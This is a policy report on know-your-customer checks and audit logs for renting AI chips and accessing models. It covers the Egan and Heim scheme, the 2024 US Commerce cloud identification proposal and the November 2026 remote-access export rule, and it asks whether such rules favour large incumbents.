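# Know-your-customer rules and audit trails for access to AI models: what they require and whether they entrench incumbents

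## Who can be made to check customers, and what entrenchment means

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are, check their claims against evidence, and keep watching for warning signs. Banks have worked under such rules for decades because governments wanted help finding money launderers and people who finance terrorism. Since 2023, governments and companies have been extending the idea to artificial intelligence, where the customer is someone who rents the specialised chips that run AI models or someone who sends requests to a model. The identity check often comes with a duty to keep an audit trail, a set of logs that lets an investigator later reconstruct who did what.

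Supporters of know-your-customer rules hope to keep advanced computing away from hostile militaries and to catch people who use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics worry about privacy and competition. Checks require money and trained staff, and the market leaders have the most of both. A rule written for security might therefore protect the hyperscalers (the few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) from smaller rivals, or the leading model developers from newcomers. Much depends on which firms have to do the checking, because firms at different points in the supply chain know very different things.

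### One request, six parties

Suppose a chemist at a drug company types a question into a research assistant that the company bought from a small software firm. The firm has no model of its own, so it sends the question through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that another company runs. An AI developer trained the model, and a cloud company hosts it on chips it bought from a manufacturer or a distributor. Each of these parties deals directly with only one or two of the others.

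The chip seller knows who bought the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that US exporters screen every buyer against government lists, establish who ultimately owns the buyer, resolve any red flags (such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business) and attest to all this on a standard form. Screening software with old or incomplete data can still miss a buyer who hides behind layers of companies. After delivery, the seller can no longer see what happens to the chips. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can call an exported chip back or control what its owner does with it.

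A compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, sees much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. Providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, much of which a customer can fake. They also know which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, which a customer can hardly fake because the bill depends on them. Many also record power draw and the traffic between machines, and from these they can probably tell a large training run from a service that answers requests. In published experiments, classifiers sorted AI workloads by model design with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high where each false alarm could send a report to a regulator. Providers do not normally see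 the customer's code or data, so a cloud that only rents out machines would not see the chemist's question.

A model developer that serves its own model has the question, the answer and the account that sent the question. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four authenticate accounts and can trace requests back to them. Ansari rightly distinguishes this from full KYC, since a valid login proves only that somebody holds the credentials. And in the chemist's case, the account belongs to the software firm.

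When a cloud company offers another firm's model to its own customers, the rules of both firms apply to the same request. Google runs its own classifier for suspected child-abuse images on the Anthropic models it hosts, in addition to Anthropic's filters. Resale also makes it harder to know who is using the model. If a software firm sells a product built on the model to a drug company, the software firm knows the drug company from a contract and an invoice, and the drug company knows the name of the chemist who uses the product. The model's developer may know neither the drug company nor the chemist. The firms in the middle of the chain can therefore read the request, but the reliable information about who sent it is held by the chemist's employer, which has no particular reason to pass it on.

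The chain has fewer links in two cases. Some developers own their data centres, and Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal supply too, so that a firm cannot avoid them on the grounds that it is not a customer. Open-weight models also shorten the chain, because anyone can download their trained parameters. If the drug company had run one on its own machines, no cloud provider, developer or reseller would have seen its question. Ansari regards this as a growing gap in any scheme that relies on intermediaries.

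### The steps that banks developed

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standard for banks. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarizes its Recommendation 10 as requiring banks to verify clients' identities, identify beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a client) and understand the purpose of the relationship. US law adds risk assessment, closer scrutiny of risky customers, continuing monitoring and reports to the government. Egan and Heim have outlined similar steps for cloud providers, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has outlined them for AI companies. The combined steps are as follows.

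| Step | What a bank does | What an AI service would do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Takes a name, address and date of birth, or a company's registration details | Takes the same details, and asks what the customer wants the chips or the model for |
| Verify | Compares the claim with documents and public registers | Checks an identity document or a photograph of the user, or looks the company up in a business registry |
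| Find the beneficial owner | Traces the people behind a company | Traces the people behind a firm that rents chips or buys model access, and asks about any sublessors |
| Rate the risk | Weighs nationality, occupation and source of funds | Weighs ownership, country, funding, scale of computing and the capabilities the customer wants |
| Monitor | Watches for transactions that do not fit the profile | Watches chip-hours (a cloud), or prompts and answers (a developer) |
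| Report | Sends suspicious-activity reports to a financial intelligence unit | Alerts a government agency or the police |
| Keep records | Stores identity papers and transaction histories | Stores identity papers, decisions to grant or refuse access, and usage logs |

Some of these steps carry over easily. A company that can afford to train a large model has already shown its ownership papers to a bank, so Egan and Heim expect little trouble collecting them again. They use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. A private person with a monthly subscription has no beneficial owner to identify.

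Risk rating is harder. Banks traditionally built a customer's profile at sign-up and often left the rating unchanged until someone updated it by hand. As a result, they missed later changes in behaviour, according to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025). Newer systems update the rating as new data arrive. An AI service would need something similar, since a customer who signs up to run a small website may ask for thousands of chips a few months later.

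Monitoring prompts is a different kind of task from monitoring payments. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient. A prompt asking for the weak points in a bank's software may be worded the same whether it comes from a security firm the bank has hired or from a thief. BlueDot Impact uses nearly the same example to argue that a developer should serve the security firm and refuse an unknown entity in North Korea. On this view, knowing who the customer is helps the developer judge what the request is for.

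US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers evaded the rule by splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. AI customers could similarly divide work among several providers or countries, a weakness noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). According to Egan and Heim, US banks also largely ignored the reporting duty until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. A KYC rule may therefore cost companies of any size almost nothing until a regulator begins to issue penalties.

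### Identity records and usage logs

An identity record describes a customer, including their name, documents, owners and risk rating. The checker creates it when the customer signs up and updates it occasionally. A usage log describes an event, such as a request to a model from a given account at a given time, and may include the text and any safety flag. A busy service may produce millions of logs for every identity record. How much the logs should contain and how long they should be kept are separate disputes.

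Identity records and logs are each of limited use alone. A provider that keeps only identity records can refuse a company on a sanctions list, but it cannot tell afterwards whether an approved customer did anything wrong. If it keeps only logs, it can see that one account spent a week asking how to break into hospital networks, but it can trace that account only to an email address and perhaps a stolen card. Linking the two lets an investigator attribute an incident to a person or company. It also lets the provider notice that five accounts belong to one owner, and block the owner instead of closing the accounts one at a time. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) depends on this link. Providers would tie every log of computing use to a verified identity, deny unverified users access above a threshold, and open both sets of records to inspectors.

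Heim and colleagues separate record keeping from verification, and the difference matters for cost. Record keeping mostly means storing data that the provider's systems already generate for billing and maintenance. Verification means using those records to confirm that the customer is real, or that a workload matches what the customer declared. Many firms could probably manage the storage, but verification requires people who can judge doubtful cases.

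Critics are also alarmed by the linking of customers' identities to records of their use. People confide in chatbots, and BlueDot Impact notes that attaching a verified name to those conversations could cause many kinds of harm. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that KYC checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy regulation, and questions whether monitoring customers' activity at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme concerns a small number of corporations, whose data European privacy law protects far less strictly than that of individuals. That is a fair answer for large training runs, but it doesn't apply to the checks that developers make on ordinary users.

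### Where the proposal came from

Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, brought KYC into the debate over AI regulation in May 2023 with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The paper divided AI into layers, from data centres at the bottom to applications at the top, and proposed different duties for each. Governments would license the most capable models and the data centres that ran them. Developers of powerful models would have to "know the cloud" on which they deployed, by using only licensed data centres. Cloud operators would have to know the customers using a model, at least for sensitive purposes, and might report computing use that looked like a large training run. Microsoft left open who should collect and hold customer data in each situation, an awkward question given the chain above.

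A month later Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, called the idea "KY3C", meaning know one's cloud, one's customers and one's content, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023). Smith conceded that the European Union's draft AI Act contained no express KYC requirement but thought the approach key to meeting the law's aims. That September, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, he welcomed a regulatory framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had released. The testimony's proposals included KY3C, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft Vice Chair and President Brad Smith testimony before Senate on AI*.

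Microsoft stood to gain from rules that it and OpenAI could readily meet, because it sold cloud services and had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use. Its blueprint nevertheless says that licensed infrastructure need not belong to a hyperscaler, that developers should have several licensed vendors to choose from, and that a developer could qualify to run its own infrastructure. A white paper cannot settle whether a licensing office would approve small applicants.

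Egan and Heim developed the idea into a detailed scheme in October 2023. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which would reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own suppliers. They also thought cloud access was easier to control than chip sales. A cloud company can meter its customers' use and cut it off at any time, while a chip seller loses track of a chip after delivery and a buyer can pool many small purchases. The scheme also had a domestic purpose. Whoever rents the most computing power is probably building the most capable models, so the government could use the records to identify whom to talk to about safety.

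Their checks would apply only above a threshold, counted in computing operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's maximum use by multiplying the number of chips, the rental time in seconds and each chip's top speed. For example, a customer who ran 10,000 chips without pause for 90 days, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would use about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at roughly the computing power that went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, this customer would trigger the first warning on day 58 and finish at 78%, just short of the second. At 100%, the provider would have to complete its checks or end access. The count overstates the computing power used to train any single model, because developers also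 use computing power for experiments. Egan and Heim put total use at perhaps two to four times that of the final training run.

For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, board and tax number. It would also collect the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. The provider would ask what the computing power was for and who else would use it, check the answers against registries, and report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile. Unclear funding and strong ties to a country of concern would count towards such a profile.

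Egan and Heim were optimistic about competition. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so they thought the burden would fall only on firms able to absorb it, and the providers with the most advanced chips also tended to have the most resources. Heim and colleagues also expected a limited effect on competition, for the same reason, but left a full antitrust analysis to others. This argument depends on the threshold continuing to exclude smaller customers. Egan and Heim expected more customers to cross it as training runs grew, and they left the running of finished models out of scope. Ansari argues that models now gain much of their ability while running, from longer reasoning and tool use. Rules extended to cover the risk at that stage would affect a vast number of small customers, for whom the argument about $50 million training runs does not hold.

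### Four tests of entrenchment

Entrenchment here means a lasting advantage that a rule gives to firms that are already large, beyond what they would have had without it. Heim and colleagues observe that the cloud industry has consolidated because of economies of scale, so a hyperscaler's large market share after a KYC rule does not by itself prove entrenchment. One has to find a mechanism through which the rule added to that share. Four are plausible, and a given rule may involve any number of them.

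The cost test is whether the cost of compliance per customer falls as a firm grows. It does if most of the cost is fixed, as it is for legal advice, screening software and a trained reviewer on call. If these cost every provider $1 million a year, a provider with 500 customers pays $2,000 per customer and one with a million customers pays $1. A neocloud, a smaller or newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, may have a high cost per customer, but if its customers are few and spend heavily, cost as a share of revenue is the better measure. A threshold that spares small transactions, or a cheap outside service that does the checking, would reduce the advantage of larger firms.

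The exemption test concerns who receives licences, waivers and places on approved lists. A neutrally worded rule can still favour large firms, because they have the certifications, lawyers and contacts with officials that make approval quick. Egan and Heim saw some of this danger. They considered Microsoft's support to be goodwill worth using, but still urged the government to bring in outside expertise to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

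The third is the rival-information test, which is whether the checker learns things about its competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to developers whose models compete with their own or their partners'. A file of the kind that Egan and Heim describe would show the cloud company a rival's owners, funding and purpose, and perhaps the timing of its next big training run. The cloud company already knows some of this from the rival's orders, so the test covers only what the duty adds. The same conflict arises when a developer vets applicants for access to its model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders early access to AI, suggests that a third party run the vetting where an applicant competes with the developer. Sharing customer names between providers would help to catch customers who split their orders, but it raises a related worry, and Egan and Heim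 warn that US antitrust law may restrict it. They suggest cryptographic methods that reveal only the names on both lists.

The final test, flight to safety, concerns customers rather than providers. A business that depends on a model may fear that a small supplier will fail an audit, lose its licence or mishandle the passports of the business's employees, and may switch to a well-known supplier even if the small one complies fully. This can happen without regulators favouring anyone. Customers can also move the other way. Egan and Heim feared that strict American rules would push customers who value privacy towards providers in countries with looser rules. Evidence of flight to safety would include customers switching after a rule takes effect, or contracts beginning to require a certified supplier. Complaints from small firms before the rule takes effect are weaker evidence, because small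 firms have reason to complain about any new cost, even one that burdens their larger rivals just as much.

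## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme three months after Egan and Heim published theirs, which would check only the few customers who use enormous amounts of computing power. The department's draft rule of 29 January 2024 would have required every American company that sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of basic computing resources over the internet, to identify all its foreign customers, including a person renting one small server. The department appears never to have issued a final version. The proposal is still useful evidence on cost because the department published detailed estimates, which a trade group for small hosting companies disputed.

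### Two orders with different purposes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carries out instructions from two presidents. Donald Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers and cutting off those who abused the service. The department asked for early comments in September 2021, received 21, and did not publish a draft for more than two years.

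Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added requirements for AI. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

A hacker may need one cheap server, while the developer of a powerful model needs thousands of chips. The department wanted to catch both, so it set no minimum size for the identity checks. A small web host with no AI chips therefore came under the same rule as Amazon.

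### Who had to check, and what they had to collect

The department counted a service as IaaS if it gave customers processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which they could run software that was "not predefined". This included free trials, content delivery networks (which keep copies of web pages close to readers) and proxy services (which relay a user's traffic), but not domain name registration. American resellers of cloud services had the same duties as the companies that owned the machines, but a foreign subsidiary of an American provider did not count as a provider.

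The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centres and domain registries, argued that hardly anyone could tell which services this definition covered. A customer of a content delivery network does not run software on it in any ordinary sense. If storing a customer's code were enough, email and blogging services might be IaaS too. Some commenters wanted a definition that broad. The coalition cites the Motion Picture Association, which had argued in 2022 that web hosting and domain registration should count.

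The draft required each provider to write a Customer Identification Program, which set out how it would identify customers and was suited to its size, products and risks. The provider first had to decide whether a new customer, and every beneficial owner behind it, was a "US person": a citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law or anyone located in the country. The draft used the same definition of a beneficial owner as Egan and Heim. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the remaining duties did not apply.

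For a foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the provider had to collect at least:

- a full legal name or, for a business, every name it traded under;
- an address and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- for an organisation, the country whose law governed it and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
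- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The department left out national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify. The internet addresses would have served as a limited usage log, linking the name on the account to particular times of use but not to anything the customer did.

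Before opening an account, the provider had to verify the customer through documents, other methods or both, until it could reasonably believe it knew who the customer was. The program had to explain when the provider would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, when the provider would close an unverified account, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could seek redress. The provider had to keep the identifying details, a copy or description of the documents, and a record of how it resolved any discrepancy. It could delete these records two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

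Under the proposal, a provider had to certify to the department every year that it had reviewed its program and updated it for new products and threats. With the certification it submitted a form covering its verification tools, how many customers and staff it had, its foreign resellers, and every foreign account it had failed to verify. A new company had to file before it accepted its first foreign customer. The civil penalty for a violation could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

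The proposal would have let a company that only resold American cloud services adopt its supplier's customer identification program, if the supplier agreed, instead of writing its own. That would have helped small resellers of Amazon's or Microsoft's services, but not small hosts with their own machines, which are the kind of company that actually competes with Amazon and Microsoft.

The proposal would also have made American providers oversee their foreign resellers. Providers would have had to collect each reseller's certification, produce its written program within ten days if the department asked, and drop any reseller that did not correct its failings within 30 days. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that customer lists are among a reseller's most closely guarded assets, and feared that suppliers would need those lists in order to comply. The draft did not clearly require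 resellers to hand over their lists, because it made them check their own customers. But a supplier would have learned from the yearly form how many customers its reseller had, which is useful if the supplier also sells directly in that country.

### Reports on AI training

Apart from the identity checks, the proposal required providers to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or writing deceptive messages. The duty began when the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction, which the draft defined to include awareness that it was highly probable. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report if it has reason to believe that the developer will spend the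 credits on training such a model.

The proposal gave the provider 15 days to file a report. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report had to include the customer's identifying details, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and finish dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected its model weights (the trained parameters), and any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed the weights.

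The draft did not state how large a model had to be to qualify. The department planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of computing power, and to revise them as the technology changed. Egan and Heim's scheme had depended on a number that a provider could compare with its bills. The coalition argued that without such a number almost any model might qualify, since even a program that generates telephone numbers could help a fraudster.

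The coalition also said that providers cannot see what customers run, and asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own declaration. The claim about visibility is too strong for the largest training runs, which Heim and colleagues expect providers to recognise, but it is more persuasive for smaller jobs. A declaration would cost little, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false one.

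These reports matter for the rival-information test because, under the draft, a hyperscaler would have learned how much computing a foreign developer planned to use and when its next model would finish training, even if the developer had dealt only with a reseller. The department limited access to the records to employees who needed them. That reduces the danger, but some employees of a competitor would still have the information.

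### The exemption and the special measures

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program. It would have to show the Secretary of Commerce that it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a system for detecting and responding to warning signs such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity. The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve the system, and the provider would have to train staff and supervise resellers. The Secretary would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, then weigh how well the system worked, how far the provider cooperated with law enforcement, and whether it had joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training and send the Commerce Department a yearly notice, and the Secretary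 could withdraw the exemption at any time.

A hyperscaler already has a large security team and regular contact with law enforcement, while a host with 30 employees might have to build most of this from nothing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the exemption to cost more than the program it replaced, and saw little reason to invest in an approval with no deadline for a decision and no protection against withdrawal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also pointed to this lack of assurance in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It suggested instead a broad exemption for companies that take security seriously, with extra duties only for those that do not.

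The department had anticipated some of this. It promised to consider each company's size when judging its system, and it expected the consortium to lend tools and expertise to smaller providers. The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, says it began a study of how such a consortium might work. We don't know whether small firms would have received exemptions as readily as large ones, because the department never got as far as granting any.

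Under the "special measures", the Secretary could ban or restrict cloud accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American services in cyberattacks, or for people in a country where such abuse was common. Before imposing a measure, the Secretary had to consult other departments and consider whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. A measure lasted at most 365 days unless the Secretary renewed it, and providers had 180 days to comply.

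### What the department thought it would cost

The department did not know how many companies the rule would affect and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The low figure was a core group of American providers. The high figure added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, although the department had no data on how many of them sold cloud services. It estimated the total yearly cost at $270,672 to $171.7 million. It did not give separate costs for small and large firms, but a cost per firm can be calculated from its figures.

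| Task | Low estimate per firm | High estimate per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Write the program (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Check new customers (yearly) | $3,894 for 100 accounts | $38,940 for 1,000 accounts |
| Update the program (yearly) | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certify it (yearly) | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Instruct foreign resellers, if any (once) | $15,730 | $15,730 |
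| Process reseller and AI-training reports, if any (yearly) | $4,084 | $11,000 |

A firm with no foreign resellers and no reports to process would therefore spend about $11,200 at the start and between $10,500 and $82,200 a year. The department expected firms to spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule and writing and implementing a program, then 91 hours a year updating and certifying it. Each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39.

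The estimated costs are modest, but small firms would pay more per account. At the low estimates, a company with 100 new foreign accounts a year would pay about $105 for each, while one with 1,000 would pay about $46, because updating and certification would cost each company the same total amount.

The department estimated that 99% of the telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, and that four large providers dominated the cloud market. It considered exempting small firms but decided against it, reasoning that attackers could use any unregulated provider to reach the wider network. This argument is sound for hackers, who would move to hosts that did not verify identities, but much weaker for AI training, which a small host without thousands of advanced chips could not support.

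### How small hosts answered

One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave the most specific reply on cost. It estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program, over 100 times the department's figure of $9,440. Sign-up systems at such companies collect what they need to take a payment, but they cannot examine a passport or compare it with a live photograph. The provider would therefore have to hire a verification company, rebuild its sign-up process around that company's service, and create secure storage for documents it had never held.

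The coalition did not name the member or break down the sum, and it wanted the department to withdraw the rule. But the department's tables include only the working hours of managers and lawyers, and nothing for engineers, software, verification services or storage. The true cost for a small host must therefore be higher than the department's figure, by an amount that would depend largely on the price of an outside verification service that fitted its systems.

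The coalition also disputed the department's estimate that the rule would cover 25 to 1,837 companies. The census category for hosting and data-processing companies has more than 17,000 members. If web hosting counted as IaaS, the number of new accounts would far exceed 1,000 a year per firm. To estimate the cost of a check, the coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review cost between $500 and $4,500. This comparison probably overstates the cost, since banks have to do much more than the draft required, which was mostly to establish a name and an owner.

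Its best argument is that a provider must check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. If the provider took people at their word, foreign customers would claim to be American, as ITIF also noted. The draft required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. A small host with ten American customers for every foreign one might therefore have to run eleven checks for each one the department had counted.

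The coalition's fallback proposals would have removed most of the expense. They would have exempted cheap services for individuals and small businesses, and let providers of other services treat a customer as American based on a US internet address, a US billing address or a signed statement. An attacker can obtain a US internet address in minutes, so a rule with these exceptions would have caught few of the hackers Trump's order targeted.

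Other groups also said the burden would fall more heavily on smaller companies, without giving figures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly and burdensome, "especially to small businesses", and wanted the government to revise or rescind order 13984. The software trade association SIIA also expected smaller companies to suffer most. The Digital Chamber (2024), which represents blockchain companies, said that small operators in decentralised networks may have no direct relationship with their customers.

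### Objections from large companies and privacy groups

The largest cloud companies also objected to the draft. Microsoft had promoted KYC for cloud companies only a year earlier, but it asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", as Friedman reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024). Friedman also reported that Amazon Web Services raised security concerns and that BSA, a software industry group, wanted a narrower rule with lower costs.

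This is some evidence that the largest companies did not want the rule as a barrier to smaller ones, but it could still have become one if they bore its costs more easily. The coalition expected large providers to manage eventually, at great expense, while small ones without legal and compliance staff carried more legal risk. ITIF warned that customers abroad would choose non-American clouds to avoid reports to the US government, and that France, whose security label already shuts out American providers, could use the rule to further justify excluding them. The draft might therefore have helped the hyperscalers compete with small American hosts but hurt them against foreign clouds.

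Many commenters doubted that the checks would stop attackers. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse and that demand for stolen identities would grow. ITIF gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years. Checking a passport when an account opens does not stop an attacker from taking over the account later. The department mainly wanted records that investigators could obtain afterwards. A false name would be of limited use to them, but the payment details and internet addresses recorded with it might still help.

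The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supported the proposal's aim but argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the required AI-training reports conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. The act bars providers from giving the government subscriber details such as telephone and card numbers without a subpoena or other legal process, and the reports would have contained those details. CDT urged the department to drop the compulsory reports or explain how they complied with the act, and to collect less data and keep it for a shorter time. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) argued that the department was exceeding its authority by covering transactions that involved only American parties.

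### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024 with 522 submissions, and the law firm Akin expected a final rule to follow (*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). None seems to have appeared. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the measure as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). American cloud companies therefore have no general duty under this proposal to identify their foreign customers.

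Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the AI-training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. Order 13984, which he issued in his first term, remained in force. It is the source of the identification program, the exemption and the special measures. The draft lists order 13984 among its legal authorities, but not order 14110. The department could in principle still finish the identity-check rules, but the AI reports would need a new order or some other legal basis.

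In November 2026 the bureau turned to export-control law instead. Its interim rule requires licences for renting out large amounts of advanced computing power to customers tied to China and certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule includes customer checks, but they concern advanced chips, so it should have little effect on ordinary web hosts.

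## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips remotely

Export-control law lets the US government restrict what happens to American technology after it leaves the country. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, used this power to limit who may rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect as soon as the Federal Register published it on 19 November. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

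BIS created two licence requirements. One applies to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. The other applies to shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. American companies can avoid the shipment licence if their suppliers file monthly reports, but they cannot avoid the rental licence.

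### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

In October 2023, a year after the first restrictions on chip sales to China, BIS extended them to chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. It did not state whether a Malaysian data centre that bought chips to rent them to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. Some of the chips probably went on to China as well.

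Renting looked lawful because BIS had long treated it that way. In January 2009 the bureau advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company sends the customer no goods, software or technology. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, but did not mention renting. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators, until further notice, to keep using the chips they had.

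Meanwhile, BIS had made some direct sales to China easier. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include certifying that the United States has enough supply, having a third party test the chips in the United States, and adopting safeguards on know-your-customer checks and remote access. Without these safeguards, a licensed Chinese buyer could rent its H200s to a company that BIS would never license.

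### When a rental needs a licence

The rental licence requirement is in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's client guide *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides, or is expected to provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

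TPP stands for total processing performance. BIS calculates it by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, so 12 million is the total for about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), crediting the news site TechCrunch, gives the same figure for H100s or H200s. If the chips were three times as fast, 250 would reach the limit.

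The threshold is low by the standards of the leading developers. A customer running 750 H100s at top speed for 90 days would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and at that rate a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years. Unlike Egan and Heim, BIS also aims to stop restricted companies from running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. It cites the use of such models for weapons design and cyber-espionage.

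Because TPP measures speed, the length of the rental appears not to matter. A bill for 18,000 chip-hours could mean 750 H100s for a day, which is right at the limit, or 25 H100s for a month, which is far below it. A provider therefore has to know how many chips each restricted customer can use at once, which billing totals don't show.

The exporter does not need a licence if it reports the arrangement to BIS and the customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products on a shopping site. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts this exception because it gives operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

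BIS will review applications for the rental licence case by case. On paper, this makes renting the best chips easier than buying them, because BIS still presumes it will refuse direct sales to restricted companies, except for H200-class chips bound for China or Macau.

### How BIS counts chips across data centres

BIS adds up the access that a restricted company has at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several linked buildings. Data centres are linked if they are connected, even only digitally, so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The following examples use 16,000 TPP per H100 and assume that the data centres are outside the United States.

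| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
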